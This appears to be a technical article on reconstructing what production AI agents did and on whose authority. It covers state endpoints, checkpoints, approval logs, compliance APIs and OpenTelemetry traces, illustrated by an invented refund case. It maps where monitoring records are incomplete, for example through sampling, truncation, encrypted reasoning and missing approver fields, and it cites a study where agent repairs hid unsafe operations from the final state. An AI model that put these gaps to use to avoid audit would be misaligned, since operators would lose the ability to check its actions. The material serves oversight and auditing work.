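# Tracing the decisions of AI agents in production: state endpoints, OpenTelemetry and audit logs

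## Agents, state, traces and audit records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending a payment, and receives the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process orders. The company or person that runs an agent is its operator. The model usually runs on the servers of another company, the provider, and the agent calls it over the network.

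When an agent does something wrong or surprising, the operator has to work out what happened from what the agent and the systems around it recorded at the time. With ordinary software, a programmer can often find the rule that produced a result by reading the source code. An agent's code usually contains no such rule, because a model made the choice in response to text that differs from run to run. Operators therefore depend much more on records to explain what an agent did.

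### The agent loop and its state

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the central mechanism of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program builds a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The agent program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

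Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for that company's agent toolkit, and GitHub's *The agent loop* adds that each pass through the loop in its Copilot command-line agent is exactly one call to the model. Vendors don't yet use terms consistently, which makes their logs harder to compare. A "turn" in Codex runs from the user's message to the agent's answer and can include hundreds of tool calls, while a turn in Anthropic's toolkit is one round trip of model output and tool results.

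Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, partly so that it can serve customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data. The conversation is part of the agent's state, which is everything the program has at a given moment, including messages, tool results, variables, pending actions and approvals. State also includes memory, which *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides into short-term memory, placed directly in the prompt, and long-term memory, usually a database from which the agent fetches passages that resemble a query. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state at one step.

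Each Codex prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and when a setting changes midway, Codex tends to append a message instead of editing an earlier one. Investigators can therefore find nearly everything the model saw in the last request of a short run. A model can handle only a limited amount of text per call, so when a longer run passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list, which includes an encrypted item that the operator cannot read. An operator who kept only the latest state has then lost the text behind the earlier decisions. Even a complete request lacks part of the prompt, because OpenAI's server adds a system message whose content it controls.

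### An invented example: the 120-euro refund

In this invented run, a customer writes to an online shop asking for a refund on a pair of headphones, and the shop's support agent handles the message.

1. The model requests an order lookup. The order system returns the headphones, price 120 euros, delivered 45 days ago.
2. The model requests a search of the shop's policy documents. The search returns a refund policy that accepts returns within 60 days. The shop has since replaced it with a 30-day policy, but the old document is still in the search index.
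3. The model requests a refund of 120 euros. A standing rule lets the agent refund up to 150 euros without human approval, so the agent program calls the payment system, which pays.
4. The model writes to the customer that her money is on its way.

That makes four model calls and three tool calls, none of which produced an error. The current policy forbids the refund.

### Endpoints, logs, metrics, spans and traces

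An endpoint is an address from which a program can read or change a resource over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. REST, short for representational state transfer, is a common style for designing endpoints. Each resource has its own address, a few standard methods act on it (GET reads, DELETE removes), and each request includes everything the server needs to process it. In the refund run, a GET request to the order's address returns the order. The agent program can offer endpoints too, so that another program can read its messages or pending approvals. Such a read normally returns the state at the time of the request, so an investigator who sends it a week later can't see the earlier state unless the server keeps old versions.

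Telemetry is data that a system emits about its own behaviour as it runs. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines the main forms:

- A log is a timestamped message, which need not belong to any particular request. "Refund issued" with a time beside it is a log entry.
- A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. The 120 euros would disappear into the day's refund total.
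- A span is the record of one operation, with a name, timing and attributes, which are further facts attached as keys and values.
- A trace is the set of spans belonging to one request. A root span covers the request from start to finish, and the other spans sit beneath it as a tree.

If the shop traced the refund run, the root span would cover the time from the customer's message to the reply, with seven spans below it for the model and tool calls. The payment system could add its own spans if the agent passed it the trace context, which is the set of identifiers that lets separate programs add spans to the same trace.

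Google's Dapper made this structure work at scale. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains that one web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer might not be able to guess which service had made a result slow. Dapper gave all spans of a request a common trace ID and recorded each span's parent. Sigelman later co-created OpenTracing, a shared tracing standard, while Google started the similar OpenCensus. *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far* (Sigelman and McLean, 2019) acknowledges that the biggest problem with either project was that there were two of them. They merged as OpenTelemetry in May 2019. In May 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the industry foundation that hosts the project, declared it ready for widespread production use in *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces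 OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). The semantic conventions for generative AI, the agreed names for recording things like model calls, are less mature, and OpenTelemetry still described them as "emerging" after the graduation.

### Debugging telemetry and audit records

Google built Dapper to help engineers understand and speed up its services, and that purpose influenced how much trace data it discarded. On a web search cluster, tracing every request raised average latency by 16.3%, while tracing one request in 1,024 had no effect beyond measurement error. The first production version therefore kept about one trace in 1,024, and a second round of sampling discarded more before central storage. Sigelman and colleagues justified this sampling by arguing that in a busy service, a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times.

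That argument works for finding a slow server but not for investigating the refund, which happened once, to one customer. At Dapper's original sampling rate, the chance that a trace of it exists would be about 0.1%. Sigelman and colleagues recognised that sampling could miss important events in services with little traffic, and were moving to a scheme that sampled those services more heavily.

Dapper's traces were also incomplete for reasons other than sampling. To protect privacy, Dapper stored the names of the procedures that programs called on one another but not the data they sent, so by default a trace of the refund would include the call to the payment system but not the amount. Users wanted traces kept for at least two weeks, but a complaint can easily arrive later than that. Service owners could also switch tracing off, and a few programs communicated through libraries that Dapper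 did not cover.

None of this makes Dapper a bad debugging tool. An audit record has a different job. It has to contain every action within its scope, identify who or what acted and under whose permission, and make later alteration noticeable, for instance through a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest of the one before. I

n a sampled store, the absence of a refund trace means almost nothing. In an audit record, the absence of an entry should mean that the agent made no refund.

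The same software can serve both debugging and auditing. For auditing, an operator can turn sampling off, capture the content of prompts and tool calls, and store the result where the agent cannot change it. The performance objection is probably weaker for agents than it was for web search, since Dapper needed about 200 nanoseconds to create and close a span and a model call often takes seconds. Long prompts still cost money to store, and keeping customers' data in them is still a risk. A trace doesn't necessarily have any of these audit settings, so an operator who has only used traces for debugging may discover the gaps during a dispute.

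### What the agent did, on whose authority, and why

Someone investigating the refund wants to know what the agent did, what inputs and whose authority it acted on, and why it made that choice. Each question needs different evidence.

The final state can hide an agent's actions and their effects. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran agents 96 times on small workflows such as order processing, and planted faults in most of the runs, for example by making the agent update the wrong order. When the agents could repair their work after a failed final check, 99% of the runs ended in the correct state, but half still included an unsafe operation, the same share as without repair. Someone who looked only at the finished orders would have missed nearly all of these operations, which were preserved in the permanent record of each update.

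The inputs to the refund decision are the customer's message, the order data, the old policy, and the instructions and tool descriptions in the prompt. The record must include the policy text that the model received, or at least its exact version number, because the old and new versions may share a title.

The record has to include the rule or person that permitted a tool call, and the customer on whose behalf the agent acted. Permission is easy to overlook because a tool call looks the same whoever permitted it. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model chooses which tools to request, and the operator's settings determine whether the calls run. A rule can approve a tool in advance, block it, or leave the decision to an approval step. The 120-euro payment went through under a standing rule. If an employee had approved it instead, the tool call and the payment could have looked identical, but responsibility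 would lie elsewhere.

Asking why an agent made a choice can mean asking what in the context led to it or what computation in the model produced it. Much confusion comes from switching between these two meanings.

The context question is whether the agent would have acted differently if part of what it saw had been different. Wang and colleagues report a related definition of a faulty step, taken from earlier work. They write a run as alternating states and actions, σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ). Let f(σ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the run with action aᵢ corrected. Step i is faulty if the run fails as it happened but succeeds with aᵢ corrected, that is, if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1.

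In the refund example, the definition identifies a₃, the request to pay, because replacing it with a refusal makes the run end correctly. It does not identify the outdated policy, which belongs to the state s₂. The search that returned the policy, a₂, was a sensible action. To test the policy's influence, the operator has to restore the state after the search, substitute the 30-day policy and let the model choose again. This is a form of replay, and it requires a checkpoint or an equally full record. Because the model's output can vary even on identical input, the operator needs to run the replay many times with each policy and compare how often the refund appears. If the model usually pays under the old policy and refuses under the new one, the old document made the difference, and removing it from the index is a sensible fix. If the model pays either way, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps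 in an instruction to keep customers happy.

An ordinary trace does not by itself reveal a wrong decision. Wang and colleagues describe an expense agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Every span completes successfully, and the trace contains the calls from receipt to payment, but nothing in it marks the classification as wrong. Recording the inputs and outputs of each step helps, because a reviewer can then at least see "sightseeing tour" beside the category the model chose.

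The computation question concerns the model's weights and the activations computed from them during the run. Two models could both pay under the old policy and refuse under the new one through quite different internal processes, and replaying inputs and outputs might not distinguish them. Operators who use a model through a provider's API usually receive text but no activations. Those who host an open model can record internal states, as Wang and colleagues recommend, but these are large arrays of numbers that need interpreting, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from activations.

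Many models write reasoning text before they answer, but operators may not be able to read all of it. Codex receives this text as a summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt, so the operator can store both but read only the summary. Even the full text would be another output of the model, and it would take experiments to find out whether it reflects what determined the choice. In CNCF's announcement, a director at Amazon Web Services calls OpenTelemetry "how developers see inside their agents' decisions". That is fair if "inside" means the sequence of prompts, tool calls and results, but not if it means the computation that turned an old policy and a 45-day-old order into a request to pay 120 euros.

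## Agent state read through HTTP endpoints

Operators can usually recover the sequence of prompts, tool calls and results. On many platforms, they do this by sending GET requests to the server that runs the agent. A person can send these requests after a complaint, and a monitoring program can send them every few seconds during a run. The responses depend on what the server kept, which varies a good deal between products.

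### What an investigator can request

In OpenAI's *Agents API*, a session is a durable instance of an agent that works on tasks. Interfaces of this kind offer some or all of the following resources:

| Resource | What it contains | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model, instructions, tools, permission settings | The support agent's instructions |
| Session or thread | One continuing conversation or task | The exchange with this customer |
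| Run or turn | One cycle of work | From her message to the reply |
| Event | One thing that happened | The policy search returned a document |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the state at one step | Everything the program had just before the payment request |
| Approval | A decision to allow or refuse a tool call | None, because a standing rule covered the payment |

The same name can mean different things across vendors. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as graphs of steps, a thread is an ID for a series of checkpoints, according to LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2*. In Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents on Anthropic's servers, a thread belongs to one agent, and a session can have several threads, according to Anthropic's *Threads*.

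Suppose the shop has built a simple interface of its own. The investigator looks up the session by order number, gets the ID s-81, and asks for its events:

```
GET /sessions/s-81/events?order=asc

{"data": [
  {"seq": 1, "type": "message_in", "text": "I want to return..."},
  {"seq": 2, "type": "tool_call", "name": "get_order"},
  {"seq": 3, "type": "tool_result",
   "output": {"price_eur": 120, "days_since_delivery": 45}},
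  {"seq": 4, "type": "tool_call", "name": "search_policy"},
  {"seq": 5, "type": "tool_result",
   "output": {"doc": "returns-v1", "text": "...within 60 days..."}},
  {"seq": 6, "type": "tool_call", "name": "refund",
   "input": {"amount_eur": 120}},
  {"seq": 7, "type": "tool_result", "output": {"status": "paid"}},
  {"seq": 8, "type": "message_out", "text": "Your money is..."}],
 "next_page": null}
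```

Event 5 is the one that matters, because it includes the text of the old policy. Two more requests fill in the authority for the payment:

```
GET /sessions/s-81/checkpoints/5

{"after_event": 5, "instructions": "...", "messages": ["..."],
 "settings": {"refund_without_approval_eur": 150}}

GET /approvals?session=s-81

{"data": []}
```

On its own, the empty approval list could mean that nobody had to approve the refund, or that somebody approved it and the approval log did not record it. The 150-euro limit in the checkpoint makes the first explanation much more likely.

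### Checkpoints and event logs

Write S₀ for the state before the customer's message (instructions, tool descriptions, settings) and eₜ for event number t. Let f be the rule by which the agent program updates its state when an event arrives. Then

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, eₜ)

and anyone who has S₀ and events 1 to t can compute Sₜ by applying the events in order. Programmers call this design event sourcing. In the refund run, S₅ is the state the model acted on when it requested the payment. A checkpoint saves S₅ directly, at the price of storing much of the same text again at every step. A system can also combine the two, loading the last checkpoint before step t and applying only the events since then.

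Rebuilding works if the log is complete and in order, f is the same version of the code that the agent ran, and each event contains the data itself. So event 5 has to include the policy's text, not just its title.

The agent's instructions can also change after a run, as OpenAI's *Agents* lists requests that update or delete an agent. In Claude Managed Agents, each thread includes a snapshot of the agent from when the thread began, with its model, system prompt, tools, permission policies and version number. The operator can still change the configuration during a session. Anthropic's *List Events* describes an event for these changes, which contains only the changed fields and takes effect from the next turn. To find the instructions in force at the time of the refund, the investigator would start from the snapshot and apply every change that had taken effect by then.

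Summarising a long context is a harder problem, because f then includes a model call. The same history can produce a different summary each time, so the later state can't be recomputed from the earlier events unless the log contains the summary. In Claude Managed Agents, the event that records a summarisation contains only a type, an ID and a time. Suppose the agent found the 60-day policy early in a run of several hundred events, the server then summarised the context, and the agent requested the refund near the end. The event log would show that the model had received the policy, but the summarisation event would not show whether the policy was still in the model's context when it requested the refund.

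### Claude Managed Agents and LangGraph

In Claude Managed Agents, GET /v1/sessions/{session_id}/events returns a session's events, including messages, tool calls, tool results, errors, status changes, and the start and end of each model request. An investigator can filter the events by type and time.

The shop would probably connect its order, policy and payment systems as custom tools, which its own program executes. When the model requests one, the server logs the tool's name and input, and the session goes idle until the shop's program sends the result. Anthropic gives that result the type user.custom_tool_result, even though it comes from the shop's program and not the customer. The check against the 150-euro limit would happen inside that program, so no event would show it. For its built-in tools and for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for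 connecting tools to agents, Anthropic lists two permission policies, always allow and always ask. Neither includes an amount, so the shop has to enforce a rule with a threshold elsewhere and keep its own record of that rule.

Reasoning text is mostly absent too. The agent.thinking event has an ID and a time and only indicates progress. However, Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* lists thinking among what developers and administrators can see in the web console. The console also shows what a session changed in the agent's memory stores, which is worth checking when one customer's conversation seems to have affected another's.

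According to LangChain, a LangGraph component saves a snapshot of the state, called a checkpoint, at each super-step, a round in which one or more nodes of the graph run. If the order lookup and the policy search ran in parallel, a single checkpoint would cover both. Developers can list a thread's checkpoints with `get_state_history`, as a guide hosted by Mintlify shows. *List history and rehydrate*, a tutorial from the database vendor Aerospike, uses a refund agent as its example. The customer changes her mind after the agent has resolved her refund, so the developer searches the history for the checkpoint just after the order lookup, to resume from there.

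A LangGraph checkpoint covers only the graph's state. LangChain keeps long-term memory, such as user preferences and shared facts, in separate stores that several threads can use. The checkpoint includes a fact from a store if the agent copied it into its messages, but if a step only consulted the store, the investigator would need an old version of the store, as with the policy index.

### Approval logs

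When a tool call in Claude Managed Agents needs a person's consent, the decision becomes an event that contains the result and the tool call's ID, so an investigator can match each decision to one exact request. The shop's program sends the decision to Anthropic, so the shop's login system is the natural place to record which employee made it.

GL AIP, an agent platform from the company GDP Labs, has a separate approval log, which GDP Labs' *HITL Audit Log* still marks as work in progress. (HITL stands for "human in the loop".) If the shop had required approval for the refund, a query and its shortened reply might look like this:

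```
GET /agents/hitl/audit?decision_type=approved&sort_order=asc

{"data": [{
   "request_id": "hitl-req-5521",
   "decision": "approved",
   "timestamp": "2026-05-04T09:12:40Z",
   "agent": {"id": "...", "name": "Support agent"},
   "tool": {"name": "refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "A-1047", "amount_eur": 120}},
   "metadata": {}}],
 "total": 1, "has_next": false}
```

The decision can also be `rejected`, `skipped` or `timeout`, which makes it possible to tell a refusal from a request that nobody answered. The log also keeps the complete arguments, which is useful because they show whether an employee approved 120 euros or 1,200. But the listed fields don't include the approver or the session, so an operator has to add both to the metadata, which is empty by default. Otherwise the log shows that somebody approved the refund but not who, and recording who approved an action is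 the main purpose of an approval log. The log also has no field for whether the tool ran afterwards.

### Compliance APIs

Administrators use a different set of endpoints to find out who signed in, changed a role or created a key. Anthropic extended its Compliance API to the Claude Platform, its service for developers, on 30 March 2026 (*Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API*). Anthropic wrote that this version "does not log inference activities", so it leaves out what people ask the model and what the model does.

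According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Design your compliance integration*, the Compliance API does not include prompts or responses from the developer console or from workloads that authenticate with an API key. Platform customers get the Activity Feed, which lists administrative and resource events, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API* documentation. Customers of Claude Enterprise, the product that companies buy for their employees, also get chats, files, projects and transcripts of sessions in several of Anthropic's own apps.

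The shop's support agent authenticates with an API key, so the Compliance API would not return the customer's message or the refund request, even if the shop also had Claude Enterprise. A transcript would normally exist if an employee had handled the refund with Claude's browser extension while signed in to the Enterprise account.

Those Enterprise transcripts mark their gaps in unusual detail. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes a provenance field on each message of a session that ran on a user's machine. The field is empty for content that Anthropic captured at its own API. One value marks text that the user's program supplied as earlier model output but that Anthropic could not match to a captured response. Another marks missing content and gives a reason, though the reason "not captured" may also mean that Anthropic has the text and withholds it under its data policies.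 Where the program summarised its history, the transcript has a marker followed by the new content, so an investigator can often read the summary, but the endpoint may withhold part of that content if the organisation has set a finite retention period.

The transcripts leave out thinking, the system prompt and tool definitions. By default they also cut each tool result at 10,000 bytes, so the relevant clause of a long returns policy could be missing unless the investigator raises the limit.

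Administrative entries also need careful reading. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that an entry attributed to a user may come from a process Anthropic ran on the user's behalf, and that "viewed" means an app loaded a chat, possibly in the background. A chat deleted under the organisation's retention policy produces no deletion entry. Apart from some entries about access by Anthropic's own staff, recording starts when the customer first enables the API, so a company that enables it after an incident will have almost no record of it.

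### Order, pages and missed events

Timestamps don't reliably show the order of events. In Anthropic's sample reply for Claude Managed Agents, a customer's question and the agent's answer have the same timestamp, to the second. A program that requests only events later than the last timestamp it received could miss the second event. Anthropic's time filters are also named for when an event was created, but they filter by when it was processed. A sequence number avoids these problems, and Everruns' *List events (JSON)* uses one for paging backwards through a session.

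Endpoints often return the events of a long run in pages. Google Cloud's *Method: events.list* returns at most 100 events, oldest first, unless the caller asks for a different number. Someone who reads only the first page of a 300-event run would miss a refund issued after the first 100 events. Numbered pages can also repeat a record if new ones arrive during the reading. GDP Labs sorts its approval log newest first, so a new approval pushes the last record of page 1 onto page 2, and the reader counts it twice. A cursor, a token that marks a position in the list, avoids this.

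A client also has to check that no entries are missing, because Anthropic's Activity Feed provides no total count or checksum. An entry can be indexed after the client has read its time window, so moving straight on to the next window misses it. Anthropic recommends overlapping the windows, removing duplicates by ID, and logging where each export began and ended.

Live streams are a worse record than saved state. OpenAI separates events, which report progress during a run, from items, which are the saved messages and tool calls. It warns that after a lost connection, a program can recover completed work from saved items, but not every intermediate event. Items also don't show which approvals are pending, so the program has to read those from the session. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* adds that the interface does not report whether it truncated a command's output. OpenAI also exports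 each finished turn as an OpenTelemetry trace.

### Snapshots of several agents at once

Suppose the shop's support agent hands payments to a separate payment agent. A monitor reads the payment agent first and finds no refund. A second later it reads the support agent, which has meanwhile received confirmation that the refund went through. A snapshot is consistent if, for every event it includes, it also includes the events that had to happen first. The monitor's snapshot is inconsistent because it shows the support agent receiving the confirmation but not the payment agent sending it.

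Biswas (2025), in *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents*, explains why it is hard to capture the state of every agent at the same moment. No single observer sees every agent, requests take time to arrive, and a system may choose some of its agents only as the work proceeds. His method gives each agent a log of its messages and changes of status. To reconstruct the system's state at time t, the monitor reads the first agent's log up to t, finds which agents it had called by then, and repeats this down the hierarchy. Because clocks differ, it reads each called agent's log up to t plus the largest expected difference between clocks.

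That margin captures a confirmation from an agent whose clock runs fast, but it can also include something the calling agent caused after t, such as a cancellation. Matching each received message to a sent one by ID seems safer than relying on clocks alone. Biswas outlines the method but reports no test of it.

He also separates what snapshots can show from what they can't. A snapshot can show whether both agents have finished, because once that is true it stays true. It can't show the support agent's state at the moment the payment agent began to pay, unless it happens to be taken at that moment. Full event logs are better for reconstructing such moments, particularly when one server records all the agents. Claude Managed Agents logs messages between agents as separate sent and received events, and OpenAI links each command to a turn, which identifies the subagent that ran it. If the run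 is over and all the logs have survived, the investigator can read them in full and does not need a snapshot.

### Who can read the state

An endpoint that returns the refund run also returns the customer's name and whatever else she wrote. Anthropic tells administrators that credentials and personal data are not masked in its session transcripts. An attacker with a key to such an endpoint can read the customer data without tricking the agent.

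A platform that serves many companies needs tenant isolation, which prevents each company from reading the others' records. GDP Labs limits users to their own organisation's approvals, but a master key gives access to every organisation's approvals. Within an organisation, all authenticated users have the same access, so a junior employee can read every approval with its complete tool arguments.

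H Company's *List events* makes authentication optional so that people can share sessions publicly, and anyone with a shared session's link can presumably read its tool inputs too. Docker's agent server takes its network address and access token as separate options, so an operator who opens the server to other machines has to remember to set the token as well.

Read access should also exclude the power to act. According to the guide *Managed Agents*, a GET request to the events URL in Claude Managed Agents reads the log, while a POST request to the same URL can interrupt the agent or approve a pending tool call. An investigator with an unrestricted key could approve a payment by accident. Permissions tied to a purpose work better than blocking everything except GET, because Notion's *Query session events* uses POST for reading. OpenAI's *Tracing*, for example, describes a permission that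 only allows reading traces. The Compliance API has separate permissions for activity and content, but on the Enterprise side it can also delete chats and files immediately and permanently, so the operator should give investigators keys that cannot delete.

Reads can themselves be logged. Each call to the Compliance API creates an entry in the Activity Feed with the ID of the key used. Anthropic also logs its own employees' access to the data of customers enrolled in a scheme described in its *Access Transparency*. Those logs include the employee's department and a reason code, but not their email address.

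### What the refund records would settle

If the event log includes the text of each result, the shop can use it to show that the model received the 60-day policy before it requested 120 euros. The shop cannot use this log alone to show that the money moved. Event 7 contains what the shop's program reported about the payment, and a bug that turned a failed transfer into "paid" would produce the same entry. The shop would need to check the payment system's ledger to confirm whether the transfer went through.

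Whether the old policy made the difference also stays open until the shop replays the decision with the new one.

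## Agent runs recorded as OpenTelemetry traces

An agent server's event log covers only what that server handled. The refund also involved the order system, the policy search and the payment system, each with its own code and records. With OpenTelemetry, all these programs can add spans to one trace. An investigator can then follow the request from the customer's message to the payment without matching timestamps by hand.

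### From a running operation to a stored span

Instrumentation is the code that creates spans. A developer can write it by hand or install a library that adds it to an agent framework. When the agent program starts the refund tool, the instrumentation opens a span with a random ID and a start time. If another operation is already under way, the new span gets the same trace ID and records that operation's span as its parent. Otherwise, the new span becomes the root of a new trace.

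When the tool finishes, the instrumentation sets the span's end time and passes the span to an exporter, which sends spans over the network in batches. Many operators route them through a collector, a separate program between the agent and the storage system. According to Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), a collector can rename attributes to fit one scheme and remove sensitive text before forwarding the spans.

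A span can get lost at each of these stages. The exporter normally receives a span only after the operation has ended, so if the agent program crashes during the refund, the payment may go through while its span never leaves the program's memory. Exporters also drop spans when their queue is full. Storage systems limit the size of attributes, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* notes that message text may exceed those limits. If the collector removed text, the stored span lacks some of the model's input.

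### How trace context travels between programs

For the payment system's span to join the trace, the agent program has to send the trace context with its request. The usual format is the `traceparent` header, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The shop's agent might send this one, with invented IDs:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
traceparent: 00-7c1e5b0a94d24f6e8a3b6c2d1f0e9a57-b3d81f4c6a2e7095-01
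```

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the header format |
| Trace ID | `7c1e...9a57` | 32 hexadecimal digits, the same for every span in the trace |
| Parent ID | `b3d8...7095` | 16 hexadecimal digits, the ID of the span that made this request |
| Flags | `01` | The last bit is 1 if the sender may have recorded the trace, and 0 if it did not |

The payment system reads the header, opens a span with the same trace ID and records `b3d8...7095` as the parent. If it then calls a bank, it sends the same trace ID with its own span's ID as the parent. Each program therefore needs to record only its immediate caller, and the storage system can assemble the tree afterwards. An optional second header, `tracestate`, can carry data that particular tracing products need.

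The `traceparent` header doesn't identify the customer, list permissions or include a signature. Any program that can send a request can invent a trace ID or reuse a real one, so a matching trace ID is weak evidence of who called the payment system.

MCP sends its requests as JSON messages. Some of these travel over HTTP, but a tool on the same machine may receive them through its standard input, where there are no headers. In that case, the client can put the same value in the message's metadata:

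```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "refund",
   "arguments": {"order": "A-1047", "amount_eur": 120},
   "_meta": {"traceparent": "00-7c1e...9a57-b3d8...7095-01"}}}
```

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent find another and delegate tasks to it. A2A usually runs over HTTP, so the ordinary header works, but developers still have to make sure one agent sends the header and the other reads it.

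### When each agent keeps its own log

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that uses these protocols but does not pass trace context between agents. An engineer asks in ordinary language for a dashboard, and an orchestrator sends tasks over A2A to agents that write queries, match data formats and draw charts. Five of the six agents record their model and tool calls with a toolkit built on OpenTelemetry, and each writes its traces to its own log.

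To follow one request, an investigator has to join the logs of every agent it reached. Siddharth and colleagues point out that passing the trace context over A2A would make this direct. Without it, the join can be ambiguous. If two engineers ask for cost charts in the same minute, the charting agent's log contains two similar traces, and no trace ID connects either to the orchestrator's log. The investigator would have to compare times and message texts, and the texts may be missing.

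The sixth agent, which generates descriptions of data sources, does not use the toolkit. Its model calls appear in no log, so joining records can't recover them. In the paper's example workflow, this agent runs before the agents that query the data, so a mistake in its output could affect every later step. The orchestrator's trace might still include the request to the agent and its reply.

### Span types and attributes for generative AI

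Trace context connects spans, and the semantic conventions for generative AI sort them into types of operation. These are the main ones for agents:

| Operation | What the span covers | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents | None |
| `invoke_agent` | One call to an agent | The whole run |
| `chat` | One call to a model | Four spans |
| `retrieval` | A search in a document store or similar source | Inside the policy search |
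| `execute_tool` | One execution of a tool | Three spans |

Each span also has a kind. A client span measures a call to another program from the caller's side, and an internal span measures work within one program. A `chat` span is normally a client span because the model runs elsewhere, while an `execute_tool` span is internal.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines both client and internal spans for agents. An agent on a remote service such as AWS Bedrock gets a client span, and one built with LangChain inside the operator's own program gets an internal span. An investigator may find only a client span for a remote agent, because the agent's model and tool calls appear in the operator's trace only if the remote service exports its spans and joins them to that trace.

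The operator of a remote agent may also be unable to tell which model answered. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's page listed both the requested and the responding model for agent spans, but the newer version lists only the requested one. The responding model's name still appears on `chat` spans, which the operator may not receive.

Frameworks can also produce different trees for similar work. OpenTelemetry calls for an `invoke_workflow` span only where the instrumentation can reliably tell a workflow from an agent. CrewAI, which has a separate concept of a "crew" of agents, should therefore report one, while Google's Agent Development Kit treats its workflows as agents and reports `invoke_agent`. Someone comparing runs across frameworks can't assume that an extra level in the tree means an extra agent.

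The conventions give each attribute a requirement level:

| Level | Meaning | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always present | Operation; provider, on model and agent spans |
| Conditionally required | Present when a condition holds | Error type after a failure; requested model, conversation ID, and agent name and version where available |
| Recommended | Present unless there is a reason to omit it | Responding model on `chat` spans, token counts, reason for stopping, tool name, tool call ID |
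| Opt-in | Present only if the operator turns it on | Instructions, messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, search queries and retrieved documents |

The required provider attribute can be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. The instrumentation may then record `openai` as the provider when another company hosts the model. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the model names and the server address to identify the real system.

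The tool attributes include the tool's name, description, type, call ID, arguments and result, but not who approved the call or which rule permitted it. The shop can add its own attributes, such as the 150-euro limit and the version of the rule. Its investigators will understand these attributes, though other companies' tools won't recognise the names.

A tool span can be missing altogether. Agent programs often execute tools in their own code, which a library may not cover, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument those calls by hand. If the shop forgot to do this for its refund tool, the `chat` span could still show that the model stopped to request a tool, but not whether the tool ran.

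### Why message content is opt-in

The opt-in attributes include most of what an investigator wants to read. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. Privacy law may also restrict storing them, and someone who is allowed to see error rates may not be allowed to read customers' messages.

OpenTelemetry describes three options for recording content. The default is to record none. The second is to record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers most suitable when volumes are manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules that apply, as in testing. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span.

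The volume grows faster than the length of a run suggests, because each `chat` span can include the whole conversation up to that point. Suppose the first prompt has p tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each later prompt is k tokens longer than the one before. The prompts on n `chat` spans then contain

np + k · n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With p = 1,840 and k = 390, a run of four model calls stores about 9,700 prompt tokens. A run of 200 calls stores 8.1 million, although its last prompt has only about 79,000. Most of the 8.1 million are repeats, so an operator who keeps content for long runs can save a great deal by storing each message once.

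Captured text can still differ from what the model received. Libraries may let operators filter or truncate messages, and a program that uploads the text to separate storage can alter it before the instrumentation writes it to the span. An investigator should check these settings before quoting a prompt as complete.

The recommended minimum for the retrieved documents attribute is an ID and a relevance score for each document, so the shop could turn on the attribute and still have no policy text. If the old and new policies share an ID, the span would not show which one the agent received. The `execute_tool` span for the policy search can include the complete result, but only if the shop also captures tool results.

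### The refund run as a span tree

This is the refund run, with invented times and token counts. Start times are in seconds from the beginning of the run, and the trace now includes the payment system.

```
Span                              Kind      Start  Duration  Tokens in/out
invoke_agent support-agent        internal   0.00    9.62
├─ chat model-x                   client     0.02    1.38     1,840 / 46
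├─ execute_tool get_order         internal   1.42    0.11
├─ chat model-x                   client     1.55    1.61     1,985 / 52
├─ execute_tool search_policy     internal   3.18    0.34
│  └─ retrieval returns-docs      client     3.20    0.29
├─ chat model-x                   client     3.55    2.74     2,910 / 61
├─ execute_tool refund            internal   6.31    0.92
│  └─ POST /payments              server     6.36    0.81
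└─ chat model-x                   client     7.25    2.33     3,010 / 88
```

Suppose the shop used the default settings, so the trace contains no message text. The investigator can see that the agent looked up the order, then searched the policies, then ran the refund tool and then replied. The payment system's instrumentation created the `POST /payments` span, which is evidence from outside the agent program that a payment request arrived. No span has an error. A developer looking for a slow step would find that the four model calls took 8.06 of the 9.62 seconds and would probably stop looking.

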